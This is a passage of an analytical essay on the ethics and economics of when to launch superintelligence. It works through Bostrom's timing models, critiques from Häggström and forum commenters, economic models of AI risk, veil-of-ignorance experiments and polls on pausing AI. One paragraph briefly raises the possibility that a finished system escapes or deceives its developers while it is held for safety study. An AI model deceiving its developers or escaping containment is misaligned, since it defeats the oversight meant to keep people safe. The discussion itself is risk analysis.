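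(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. Bostrom also considers the possibility that life would become better, not just longer. If each year after the launch were worth twice as much as a year now, the limits would be 98.6% and 66.7%.

The 97% limit comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. The limit was 25% in the illustrative table of AI policies, where successful fast development gives generation 1 a wellbeing of 60 instead of 50. In Bostrom's calculation, success is 35 times as good as the status quo, so almost any risk is acceptable.

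The figure also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also appeared, asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average life expectancy among eight billion people would then rise by less than five hours, and the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 0.0013%.

In the version on his website, Bostrom calls it "clear" that an early launch would raise individual life expectancy, even on very pessimistic views of the risk. In the forum version he calls this "plausible", and the calculation supports no stronger claim.

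### How long to wait

Developers could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's timing model, people go on dying at a constant rate until the launch, while the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year. A fall of 10% takes a risk of 20% to 18%. If the launch comes after *t* years and the risk is then *P*(*t*), a person's remaining life expectancy is

40 × (1 − e^(−*t*/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−*t*/40) × (1 − *P*(*t*)).

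The first term is the life a person can expect before the launch. In the second, e^(−*t*/40) is the chance of surviving until then. Waiting increases the chance that the launch goes well but reduces the number of people who live to see it. The two effects balance when

risk at launch = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *k*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *k* the speed of safety progress (0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year). With those values the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. If it is already lower, waiting doesn't pay.

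The table gives some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column follows from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now: 5% | Risk now: 20% | Risk now: 50% | Risk now: 80% | Level at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
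| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

Most of the waits are short, because fast safety research soon makes the technology safe and very slow research achieves too little within the lifetimes of the people waiting. With progress of 1% a year, the calculation favours an immediate launch even at a 50% risk of killing everyone. This result follows from counting only people alive now, who have little reason to wait if they expect to die before the technology is safe.

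Bostrom's model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 1/40 a year, so 2.5% of people die in the first year. The actual figure is about 0.8% of the world's population, since 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year. Deaths are concentrated among the old, and most people face little danger for decades. Using 0.8% instead of 2.5% in the formula lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years, for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. The true answer would still be many years, but somewhat less than 11, because the death rate of any fixed group of people rises as they age.

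### Discounting and the value of extra years

So far, a year of life has counted the same however far in the future it falls. Bostrom also applies a discount rate of 3%, under which a year of life about 23 years from now counts half as much as one now. A life expectancy of 40 years is then worth about 18 present years, and one of 1,400 years is worth about 33, so success is less than twice as good as the status quo. For a choice between launching at once and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

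Ten extra years would also matter more to many people if they otherwise had 30 years left than if they had 1,390. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years if they won and killed them if they lost. Bostrom represents this with a utility function in which each further year adds less than the one before. The table shows how these changes affect the wait.

| Assumptions | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
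|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | no wait |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | no wait | 6.7 years | no wait |
| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait when superintelligence only makes life longer. If superintelligence also makes life much better, an impatient person wants the better life soon, so discounting can shorten the wait. Diminishing value lengthens the wait again, by one to four years in these cases.

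Bostrom concludes that the changes don't alter his basic result. That is fair for the middle column, where every version gives a wait of about 7 to 11 years. The last column varies much more. With the same risk and rate of progress, the best choice can be to launch today or to wait 29 years, depending on how much people care about the distant future. With a 3% discount rate, a 50% risk and no safety progress, the best policy is never to launch, so even the existing-people view can support a permanent halt.

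### A pause once the system exists

Safety research may become much easier once researchers have the finished system to study. Bostrom therefore separates the years before developers can build superintelligence from any pause between building it and releasing it. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 5% a year for five years while developers work towards the system. Once it exists, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years and 2% after that.

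The best pause in this scenario is about nine months if today's risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 2.2 years if it is 80%. If today's risk is 20% or 50% and developers could skip the five years of preparation, they should skip them and pause for 1.3 years at the end. Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would come 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have been ready.

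This advice assumes that the burst of safety progress will happen and that developers can keep the finished system contained while they study it. If the main danger is that the system escapes or deceives its developers during that period, developers who followed the advice would be hurrying towards the most dangerous stage.

Bostrom adds safety tests in a further version. The developers don't know how risky their system is, and they test it each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. In one scenario the tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Tests help in both cases because developers can launch sooner if the results are good and wait longer if they are bad.

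Medical progress without superintelligence would justify a longer pause. If ordinary research cut death rates to 1/1,400 by the time superintelligence arrived, the best pause at a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years in the five-year scenario. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such progress is, though he models safety research in great detail. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a slower pace but gave no figure.

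He also warns that real pauses may go badly. Work could move to secret or military projects, chips could keep improving so that progress is explosive when the pause ends, or a temporary ban could become permanent. He is least worried about a leading company using up its own lead on safety work, since that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. An international ban would avoid some of the problems of a national one, but it would be harder to end and might require oppressive enforcement. He does not include any of these risks when he calculates waiting times.

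### Priority for the worse off

The best launch date depends on how many years a person has left to live. The table below shows the timing formula's results for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Remaining life expectancy | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 82% | none |
| 10 years | 48% | 4 months |
| 40 years | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 73 years | 10.9% | 14.5 years |

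The woman with the incurable disease should want a launch today, while the parents of a newborn should want to wait more than fourteen years for the child's sake. The real gap between their preferred dates is probably wider, because a child's chance of dying stays low for decades.

Bostrom argues that these differences strengthen the case for an early launch if people accept prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. People who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. The old and the sick also can't wait for the odds of success to improve. Giving these people's interests extra weight therefore makes the best launch date earlier.

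Bostrom argues that poor people have less time left to live, on average, than rich people. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining life expectancy but doesn't close it. Old people may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but young people care about their parents and grandparents too, so he expects these concerns roughly to cancel out.

The argument depends on how age affects whether someone counts as badly off. Bostrom discusses four measures.

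| What makes a life go well | Who counts as worse off | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Years still to come | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| Years already lived | The young | Later |
| Total length of life | People whose whole lives will be shortest | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Reaching about seventy | People who may die before seventy | Much later |

He rejects the measure based on years already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a drug that lets them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim merely for having lived less so far.

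A measure based on total length of life treats the two patients equally. Bostrom thinks that in rich countries, people now aged around 80 will have the shortest total lives, because the very old have already passed that age and the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. Since most people are younger than 80, the measure gives less weight to the young overall and favours an earlier launch. In poor countries many infants die, so the pattern is less clear.

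Someone who thinks that about seventy years make a full life, a view Bostrom calls the "full cup", should want a much longer delay. On this view, centuries of extra life are worth little, so success is worth less. The young count as worse off because they aren't sure of reaching seventy. A failed launch would take their remaining years before that age, while people over seventy would lose little.

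Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with what usually comes with it, such as pain, loneliness and failing health, which superintelligence would supposedly remove. Even now, many old people place a high value on living longer. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

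This is a good reply to the claim that life after seventy has no value. It is less effective against the idea that everyone should have a fair share of life before anyone gets a second one. An 80-year-old may have excellent reasons to want another century, but it could still be unfair to risk a 10-year-old's life to provide it. Bostrom distinguishes this "fair innings" view from the full cup, but he doesn't show that it is wrong.

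Unlike prioritarianism, strict priority for the worst off does not let a large loss to many people outweigh a gain to the worst off. If the worst-off person is a patient with one year to live, a launch raises her life expectancy as long as the risk is below 1 − 1/1,400, or 99.93%. Everyone else would have to accept that risk for her sake. If a full life is seventy years, strict priority would go to people likely to die young. That could favour a long delay for the sake of healthy children or an immediate launch for the sake of dying ones.

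The maximin rule for choices leads to a different conclusion again, because it gives no weight to her chance of success and compares the halt only with a failed launch, in which everyone dies at once. Some people also die on the first day of a halt, so the two policies tie if we compare only the worst-off person under each. Comparing the next worst-off person, and then the next, breaks the tie in favour of the halt, since nearly everyone survives its first day. As with generations, the answer depends on whether one looks at people's prospects or at their worst outcomes.

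### Future generations, preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström admires much of Bostrom's earlier work but finds this paper alarming. He objects that it leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom's discussion of how people care about one another covers only living people, so it excludes Häggström's own concern for later generations.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom's paper measures wellbeing and largely ignores what people want. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence, and people's answers might depend a lot on their health and on how the question is worded. But anyone who would override such preferences has to justify doing so. A defender of Bostrom could say that people misunderstand their own interests,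 which Häggström calls a kind of paternalism.

His most practical objection is about consent, which he notes Bostrom doesn't mention at all. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He thinks that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, which may be too much to ask.

Bostrom replied to similar complaints from other readers on LessWrong. He wrote that he doesn't claim the existing-people view is correct, and wouldn't endorse it all things considered. He said it could be one part of a more complicated view, or one party in a "moral parliament" where different theories have votes. On consent, he said that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that analysing the options helps regardless of who decides. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for speed,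 he called that plausible.

That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it undermines the surgery comparison. A patient who chooses an operation risks only his own life, and his right to do so doesn't entitle anyone to operate on people who would rather wait.

A commenter found another difficulty in one of Bostrom's footnotes, where he says that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A procedure certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years would give an average life expectancy of 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years. That is more than 40, so the procedure passes the formula's test, though hardly anyone would accept it. The commenter adds that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse, because the 3% who survive the procedure could have descendants.

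Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The model ignores how benefits are distributed and the diminishing value of extra years, which he considers later. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. The commenter answered that the objection also applies to the later models, with smaller percentages. For instance, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching is optimal in the timing model when the risk is still 32%. The certain death of 32% of humanity would still be a massacre, though less shocking than the death of 97%.

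Another reader applied this reasoning to earlier generations. Suppose someone in 1300 had a potion with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing them all. Its expected value would be 70 years each, far more than people then could hope for, so on the existing-people view they should have drunk it. Probably nobody born since would have existed. Bostrom answered that governments also care much more about present citizens than about people in the distant future, and spend far more on them. The reader agreed, but said that giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

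A little concern for later generations changes the results considerably. A commenter who rebuilt the timing model, and found a misprint in one waiting time, assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait then grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch, by the formula, is about 6% instead of 18.6%. A five-year wait lowers the risk to 11.8% and shortens life expectancy by only about 2.4%.

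Waiting harms some people more than those averages suggest. In the model, about 12% of the people alive today die during a five-year wait, compared with fewer than 2% during the recommended eight months. The sacrifice falls mainly on the old and the sick, who may fairly ask why they should make it. But the calculation supports haste much less strongly than the eight-month recommendation suggests.

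Several readers also raised the possibility of permanent servitude to whoever controls superintelligence. A longer life would then be worse than a shorter one, but Bostrom's formulas do not account for lives worse than death.

Bostrom lists much of what his analysis omits. He leaves the interests of possible future people, and the goal of minimising the risk of extinction, for later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and how an AI might deal with other superintelligences. Nobody controls the launch date in the way the models assume. He concludes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

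### Growth, spending and extinction

The economist Charles Jones asked a similar question about income in work from 2024 that Bostrom summarises. In his model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

A simplified example, using invented figures rather than Jones's results, shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units, and a 1% rise in income adds 0.01 units. An exponent γ sets how quickly extra income loses value. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount, and when γ is 2 or 3, each doubling adds much less than the one before. If AI raises the value of a year of life by *g* units, the highest acceptable risk is *g* ÷ (6 + *g*).

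| How fast extra income loses value | Income × 10 | Income × 1,000 | Income × 10 and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 28% | 54% | 64% |
| γ = 2 | 13% | 14% | 57% |
| γ = 3 | 7.6% | 7.7% | 54% |

When γ is 2 or 3, a thousandfold rise in income justifies hardly more risk than a tenfold one, since people already have most of the benefit money can bring. Doubling their lifespan matters far more because it gives them more years to enjoy what they have, and Jones found that the acceptable risk rises greatly if AI reduces mortality. Someone who expects AI mainly to bring wealth should therefore be much more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

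In earlier work, Jones argued that safety can become a kind of luxury good. As people get richer, another purchase matters less to them, but another year of life still matters a lot, so it can make sense to slow growth or redirect research towards saving lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner drew a different conclusion from the same reasoning. If humanity can already build very dangerous technologies but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, faster growth might get it through the dangerous period sooner. This works only if people spend their new wealth on safety before the growth itself destroys them.

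Jones's later work asks how much to spend on reducing the risk from AI. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports large spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to distant generations. Suppose a country of 340 million people will pay up to $10 million to prevent one expected death. A measure that cuts the risk of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point prevents 340,000 expected deaths, so it is worth up to $3.4 trillion.

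The conclusion depends on whether any measure would reduce the risk by that much. But it doesn't depend on maximin or on a 10% risk of extinction, and it doesn't require anyone to give up the benefits of AI. It is therefore a better argument for safety research than for a halt, because supporters of a halt would also have to justify the deaths that AI might have prevented. If AI would prevent all 62 million deaths a year, a year's halt would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many people as would die because of the delay.

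### Risk ceilings and deadlines

Whether a year's delay could achieve that depends on how productive safety research is, which the economist Li Gan models in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In the model, a leading AI company divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable systems, and safety research. A regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the company.

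The risk of catastrophe at any moment is

(*h* + *k* × speed of development) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of running the current system, *k* is the danger of each step to a more capable one, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the risk. Going slower prolongs exposure to *h* and doesn't reduce the total danger from the steps, since the company still takes all of them. A slowdown therefore makes people safer only if someone uses the time to learn more about safety.

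Gan's figures are judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates all software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at nearly every intellectual task, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so *S* must reach ln 57, or about 4.05. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety research, *S* would grow by at most 0.236 a month, so reaching that level would take at least 17.2 months.

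The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy and must accept more danger or more delay.

Gan describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The company spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original development path. By then it has four times as much computing power, so research that would have taken half of its computing power takes only an eighth, and it can put the rest into safety. At the 69% level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, and they receive no services for the first two and a half years.

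Gan measures the harm of delay in lost services and leaves out deaths from disease, which can be estimated from Bostrom's assumptions. A launch with a 75% risk gives each person an average of 0.25 × 1,400 = 350 years of life, while a launch a year later with an 8% risk gives about 1,257, even after allowing for the 2.5% who die while waiting. On these figures, people alive now would gain far more than they lose from a year of safety research, and they would still gain if it lowered the risk only to 74%.

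The lower the risk, the more a delay has to reduce it. If the risk is 10%, a year's wait raises life expectancy only if it brings the risk below about 7.8%. If the risk is 2%, even eliminating it wouldn't make up for the deaths during the wait, at least at Bostrom's exaggerated death rate. Gan notes that many estimates of the risk are far below 75%, including medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. The productivity the regulator needs doesn't change if the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk, but nobody has yet measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

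## Experiments and surveys: whether people choose by the worst case

Häggström claims that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a much longer life, and researchers could test this by asking people. Rawls predicted that people who didn't know their place in society would choose rules that protect whoever ends up at the bottom, while Harsanyi predicted they would choose the highest average. Since the 1980s, experimenters have tested these two predictions by putting volunteers behind simulated veils of ignorance.

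### Groups that wanted a guaranteed minimum

*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes 98 sessions with university students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In the basic version, five students discussed four rules for sharing out income, usually for about 25 minutes, and tried to agree unanimously on one. The experimenters then picked a set of incomes that fitted the rule, assigned each student one of those incomes at random, and paid them a scaled-down version of it. Nobody knew who would get the lowest income, so everyone had a selfish reason to care how low it was.

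Suppose a group can choose among three societies. In society A, the poorest person earns $15,000 and the average is $20,000. In B the figures are $12,000 and $30,000, and in C they are $5,000 and $35,000. A group that follows maximin chooses A, and one that wants the highest average chooses C. A group that wants the highest average but insists on a minimum of $10,000 chooses B.

| Rule | Groups that chose it | Share |
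|---|---|---|
| Highest possible minimum income (maximin) | 1 | 1.2% |
| Highest average income | 10 | 12.3% |
| Highest average, with a limit on the gap between top and bottom | 7 | 8.6% |
| Highest average, with a guaranteed minimum | 63 | 77.8% |

Rawls's rule, maximin, was the least popular of the four, and Harsanyi's did only a little better. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had tried to make the students more afraid of ending up with the lowest income. In some sessions they lowered the lowest incomes and raised the highest. In others they gave each student a $40 credit and asked the group how to share out reductions, because people usually react more strongly to losses than to gains. They also ran sessions without any mention of justice, in case students were trying to please them. Across all these versions, only one group in 81 chose maximin.

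The students didn't want anyone to starve, but they worried that a high minimum income would give people less reason to work. One student, who had at first liked the idea of raising the lowest income as far as possible, asked, "Why would I want to work really hard and give them my money?" Maximin already accounts for the effect on work, because a minimum that discouraged so much work that the poorest ended up with less wouldn't be the highest possible one. But the student was also objecting to giving up income for other people's benefit, which maximin does require.

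The groups differed over how high the minimum should be. At the three North American universities, it averaged between $10,300 and $11,300 a year, just above the $10,000 that Frohlich and Oppenheimer treated as the poverty line. Polish groups set it at about $19,700. Seven Polish groups failed to agree on any rule, apparently because the experimenters there mistakenly stopped the discussions after five minutes.

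These results are strong evidence that students don't want to share out income by maximin, but weaker evidence about Rawls's restricted version of the rule, which he meant for choices with intolerable outcomes and no reliable probabilities. The worst that could happen to these students was a small payment, and in most sessions a random draw decided who received it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer admit that no wording could turn such payments into lifetime incomes.

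They also quote the philosopher Richard Hare, who objected in 1973 that Rawls's arguments for maximin support only insurance against disaster. People insure their houses because they couldn't afford to lose them. It doesn't follow that they should give up a large gain to slightly raise a minimum that is already comfortable.

A guaranteed minimum can be as strict as maximin when applied to AI. Peterson's floor of 30, for example, rules out every option in the illustrative table except the halt. The two rules differ on lesser harms. Suppose slow development couldn't kill anyone, and would either raise generation 1 to 70 or cause mass unemployment and lower it to 45. Maximin would still select the halt, which guarantees 50. People who wanted the highest average with a minimum of 40 would choose slow development unless the chance of mass unemployment was above 80%. The students' favourite rule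 therefore gives some support to halting AI to prevent extinction, but none to halting it to prevent every serious loss.

Even the support for preventing extinction is uncertain. A group that voted for a minimum always got it, and nobody asked the students whether they would accept a 1% chance that it would fail. People who buy fire insurance still drive, so wanting protection from disaster doesn't commit them to eliminating every risk of one.

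### Saving the greater number

In another series of seven experiments, with 6,261 participants, the veil led people towards the greatest total benefit (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019, *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*). One experiment used a puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push someone off a footbridge into its path. Few people approve of pushing.

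Some participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people. Pushing would then give them a five-in-six chance of survival instead of one in six. The experimenters asked what they would want purely for their own sake. These participants then answered the ordinary version of the puzzle and approved of pushing more often than people who hadn't done the exercise. Huang and colleagues found similar shifts in a medical dilemma, in a real choice between a more and a less effective charity, and in a question about self-driving cars.

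The exercise might have worked simply by making people think about numbers. To test this, the experimenters asked 735 people about a self-driving car that could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its only passenger. People behind the veil imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being a pedestrian, as if they were equally likely to be any of the ten people. The comparison group imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger. Both groups considered probabilities and other people's positions, but only the veil gave each person equal weight. People behind the veil were more likely than the comparison group to approve of a car that would swerve.

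The footbridge puzzle can't test maximin, although this result seems to count against it. Someone behind the veil might die whether or not anybody pushes, so the worst outcome is the same and maximin gives no reason to prefer either choice. A person who used maximin whenever it gave an answer, and looked at the odds only to break ties, would also want the push. The question about self-driving cars has the same structure.

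A later experiment shows how much depends on what counts as the worst outcome. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked 414 people, and then another 1,276, whether a hospital's last ventilator should go to a 65-year-old who had arrived first or a 25-year-old who had arrived moments later. Whoever got the ventilator would live to 80, and the other patient would die.

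The veil made people more willing to save the younger patient. The effect was especially large among older participants, who opposed favouring the young without the veil but supported it with the veil. For someone with an equal chance of being either patient, saving the older one means dying at 25 or living to 80, an average of 52.5 years. Saving the younger one means dying at 65 or living to 80, an average of 72.5. Maximin also favours saving the younger patient if people compare whole lives, since dying at 65 is better than dying at 25. If they count only remaining years, the worst outcome is zero either way, so maximin doesn't favour either choice. Bostrom faced the same choice of measure when he asked which age groups were worse off.

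### An AI assistant that helps the worst off

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind and the University of Oxford gave people a choice in which maximin and the highest total conflict. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analysed data from 2,101 after excluding those who failed a comprehension test. Participants played a game in which four players harvest trees from fields of very unequal quality. An AI assistant could either help the players with the poorest fields or maximise the total harvest by helping those with the richest. Some participants chose the assistant's rule before they knew which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

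Participants behind the veil told the assistant to help the worst off more often than participants who knew their position. Weidinger and colleagues measured the difference by an odds ratio, which divides the odds of choosing that rule behind the veil by the odds of choosing it without the veil. The ratio was 2.6 in their largest study of the basic game, which had 890 recruits. At that ratio, if 40% of people who knew their position had chosen to help the worst off, about 63% would have done so behind the veil. The ratio was 9.3 in a smaller first study and 2.2 in a version where people moved a figure around a screen and harvested the trees themselves.

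They also asked participants why they had chosen their rule. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for only 6.5%. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil makes people think about fairness and doesn't just make them cautious. This may be right, but participants gave their reasons after choosing, so someone who picked the rule out of caution could easily have described it as fair, especially since its label mentioned "the players who are most disadvantaged".

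Two of the studies raise further doubts about the explanation. In one, participants behind the veil favoured the worst-off position even though they knew that the other players were computer programs. The result was only just statistically significant. People have little reason to be fair to a computer program, so some of them were probably protecting themselves. The other study replaced the descriptions of the rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results. The veil then had no statistically significant effect on which rule people chose. With 235 recruits, this study could have missed a modest effect, but it suggests that the descriptions of the rules mattered.

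Another limitation is that participants could earn a bonus of at most £1.50 from the harvest. They all lived in the United Kingdom and had only two rules to choose from. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students nearly always rejected maximin when they could choose a guaranteed minimum with a high average instead. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixed rules for AI too.

### Why the veil had opposite effects

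The results on trolleys and trees are easier to reconcile once one compares what each rule would recommend.

| Experiment | Maximin selects | Highest total or average selects | What people chose behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income for five students | Highest minimum | Highest average | Mostly a mixture of the two |
| Footbridge | Neither, since someone dies either way | Pushing | More often pushing |
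| Ventilator, comparing whole lives | The younger patient | The younger patient | More often the younger patient |
| Tree harvest with an AI assistant | Help for the poorest fields | Help for the richest fields | More often help for the poorest fields |

Only the income experiments and the tree-harvesting game make people choose between maximin and the highest total or average. Some players in the harvesting game start with much less than others, so being impartial can mean helping them catch up. In the footbridge puzzle it mainly means counting lives, because everyone has the same thing to lose.

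The comparison groups also differed. People who hadn't done the footbridge exercise judged as outsiders whether it was acceptable to kill someone, and many objected. Those who imagined being one of the six had a reason to set that objection aside. In the harvesting game, players who knew they had a rich field had a selfish reason to choose the highest total, and the veil removed that reason.

The type of veil may matter too. Bruno et al. (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, used dilemmas about self-driving cars to test one veil based on Rawls's theory and another based on Harsanyi's, in which people have an equal chance of being anyone. They found that the veil affected people's judgements, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which people received information. People also made fewer utilitarian choices when they were personally involved.

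These experiments bear more directly on who should benefit from AI than on whether to risk building it, because none of them reproduces the main uncertainty about AI. Participants behind the veil don't know who they will be, while the people deciding about AI don't know what will happen. If AI kills everyone, it makes little difference whether you were rich or poor. Someone who helps the worst-off player in a harvesting game may do so out of concern for inequality, and that concern gives no particular reason to fear an outcome in which everyone dies.

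### Sharing with later generations

A few experimenters have used a veil to hide which generation a person belongs to. Wolf and Dron (2015), in *Intergenerational Sharing of Non-Renewable Resources*, gave a fixed sum of money to groups of five players, who represented successive generations. Each player in turn could take as much as they liked from what was left. The first player could take all of it, and the later players could do nothing about it.

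Some groups could first agree on how to share the money, and most of them agreed unanimously on equal shares, though nobody enforced the agreement. Groups that had made an agreement shared more equally than groups that hadn't. To Wolf and Dron's surprise, players who had bargained behind the veil, without knowing their positions, shared less equally than players who had known them from the start. Klaser, Sacconi and Faillo (2021) report in *John Rawls and compliance to climate change agreements* that, in the version Wolf and Dron published in 2020, groups that had agreed behind the veil shared no more fairly than groups that couldn't communicate.

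Klaser and colleagues also object that Wolf and Dron's design doesn't match Rawls's theory, because Rawls's imagined choosers are contemporaries and Wolf and Dron put all five generations in the same negotiation. In Klaser and colleagues' own experiment, each generation had three players, and the agreement was among contemporaries. Behind the veil, players readily agreed on a plan that would leave enough for later generations. Keeping to the plan was harder, because even small rewards could tempt players to defect and ruin it for everyone after them.

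An earlier game had a more hopeful result. Wolf and Dron report that Bahr and Requate had three players take money in turn, and that the second was likely to leave a substantial share for the third if the first had been generous. This resembles Rawls's idea that people should save as much as they would want earlier generations to have saved. It also suggests that one selfish generation can do lasting damage, because the next has less to pass on and less reason to be generous.

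The sharing games don't show whether people choose by maximin. The sum shared in Wolf and Dron's experiment didn't grow, so equal shares gave the worst-off player as much as possible and were also the obvious fair division. People would have agreed on the same plan whether they cared about the worst-off player or about fairness. The stakes also differ, because the worst outcome for a player was receiving nothing, while a mistake with AI could mean that later generations never exist, and a sacrifice now could make them much richer.

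The results matter more for whether a halt would last. If a small payment can break a plan people have just agreed to, a voluntary halt would be fragile when the reward for breaking it could be enormous wealth or military power. Unlike the players, governments can punish people who break their laws, so a halt that governments enforced might last longer. But a halt lasting several generations would also need the support of people who had never agreed to it.

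### What polls on AI measure

In a 2025 poll, 64% of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) attributes this figure to polling by the Future of Life Institute and cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in support. The Institute has called for a ban on superintelligence until those conditions are met, and two of Roussel's co-authors are affiliated with it. The figure may still be accurate, but a sponsor that promotes a policy has an interest in how the question is worded.

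The statement that 64% of Americans supported would appeal to people who follow different decision rules. Someone who uses maximin can agree with it, and so can someone who calculates expected value and thinks the present risk is too high. It can also attract both a person who expects safety research to take two years and wants a short delay, and a person who thinks the research will never succeed and in effect wants a permanent halt. The word "demonstrably" also puts the burden of proof on developers, as the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle does.

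The statement omits the downsides of waiting. Respondents might answer differently if pollsters told them that waiting could delay cures for cancer by ten years or that another country might go ahead, or if pollsters reminded them that the technology could kill them. Either wording could be accurate and still push respondents towards one answer.

Other polls suggest that people support restraint partly for reasons other than fear of extinction. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. They also report that about 60% of people supported the Institute's call for a six-month pause. If the two samples were comparable, at least 17% of people supported a pause without being concerned about extinction. They may have been worried about jobs or false information, or have thought that more testing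 was worth a six-month delay.

Roussel and colleagues treat these polls as part of the evidence that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. This matters because in their model of competition between states, governments become more willing to pause the worse they think a loss of control would be. But the polls can't show a trend because they asked different questions. The 43% figure is about a worry, the 60% about a short pause, and the 64% about a delay with no fixed end. Pollsters would have to repeat the same question to measure a trend.

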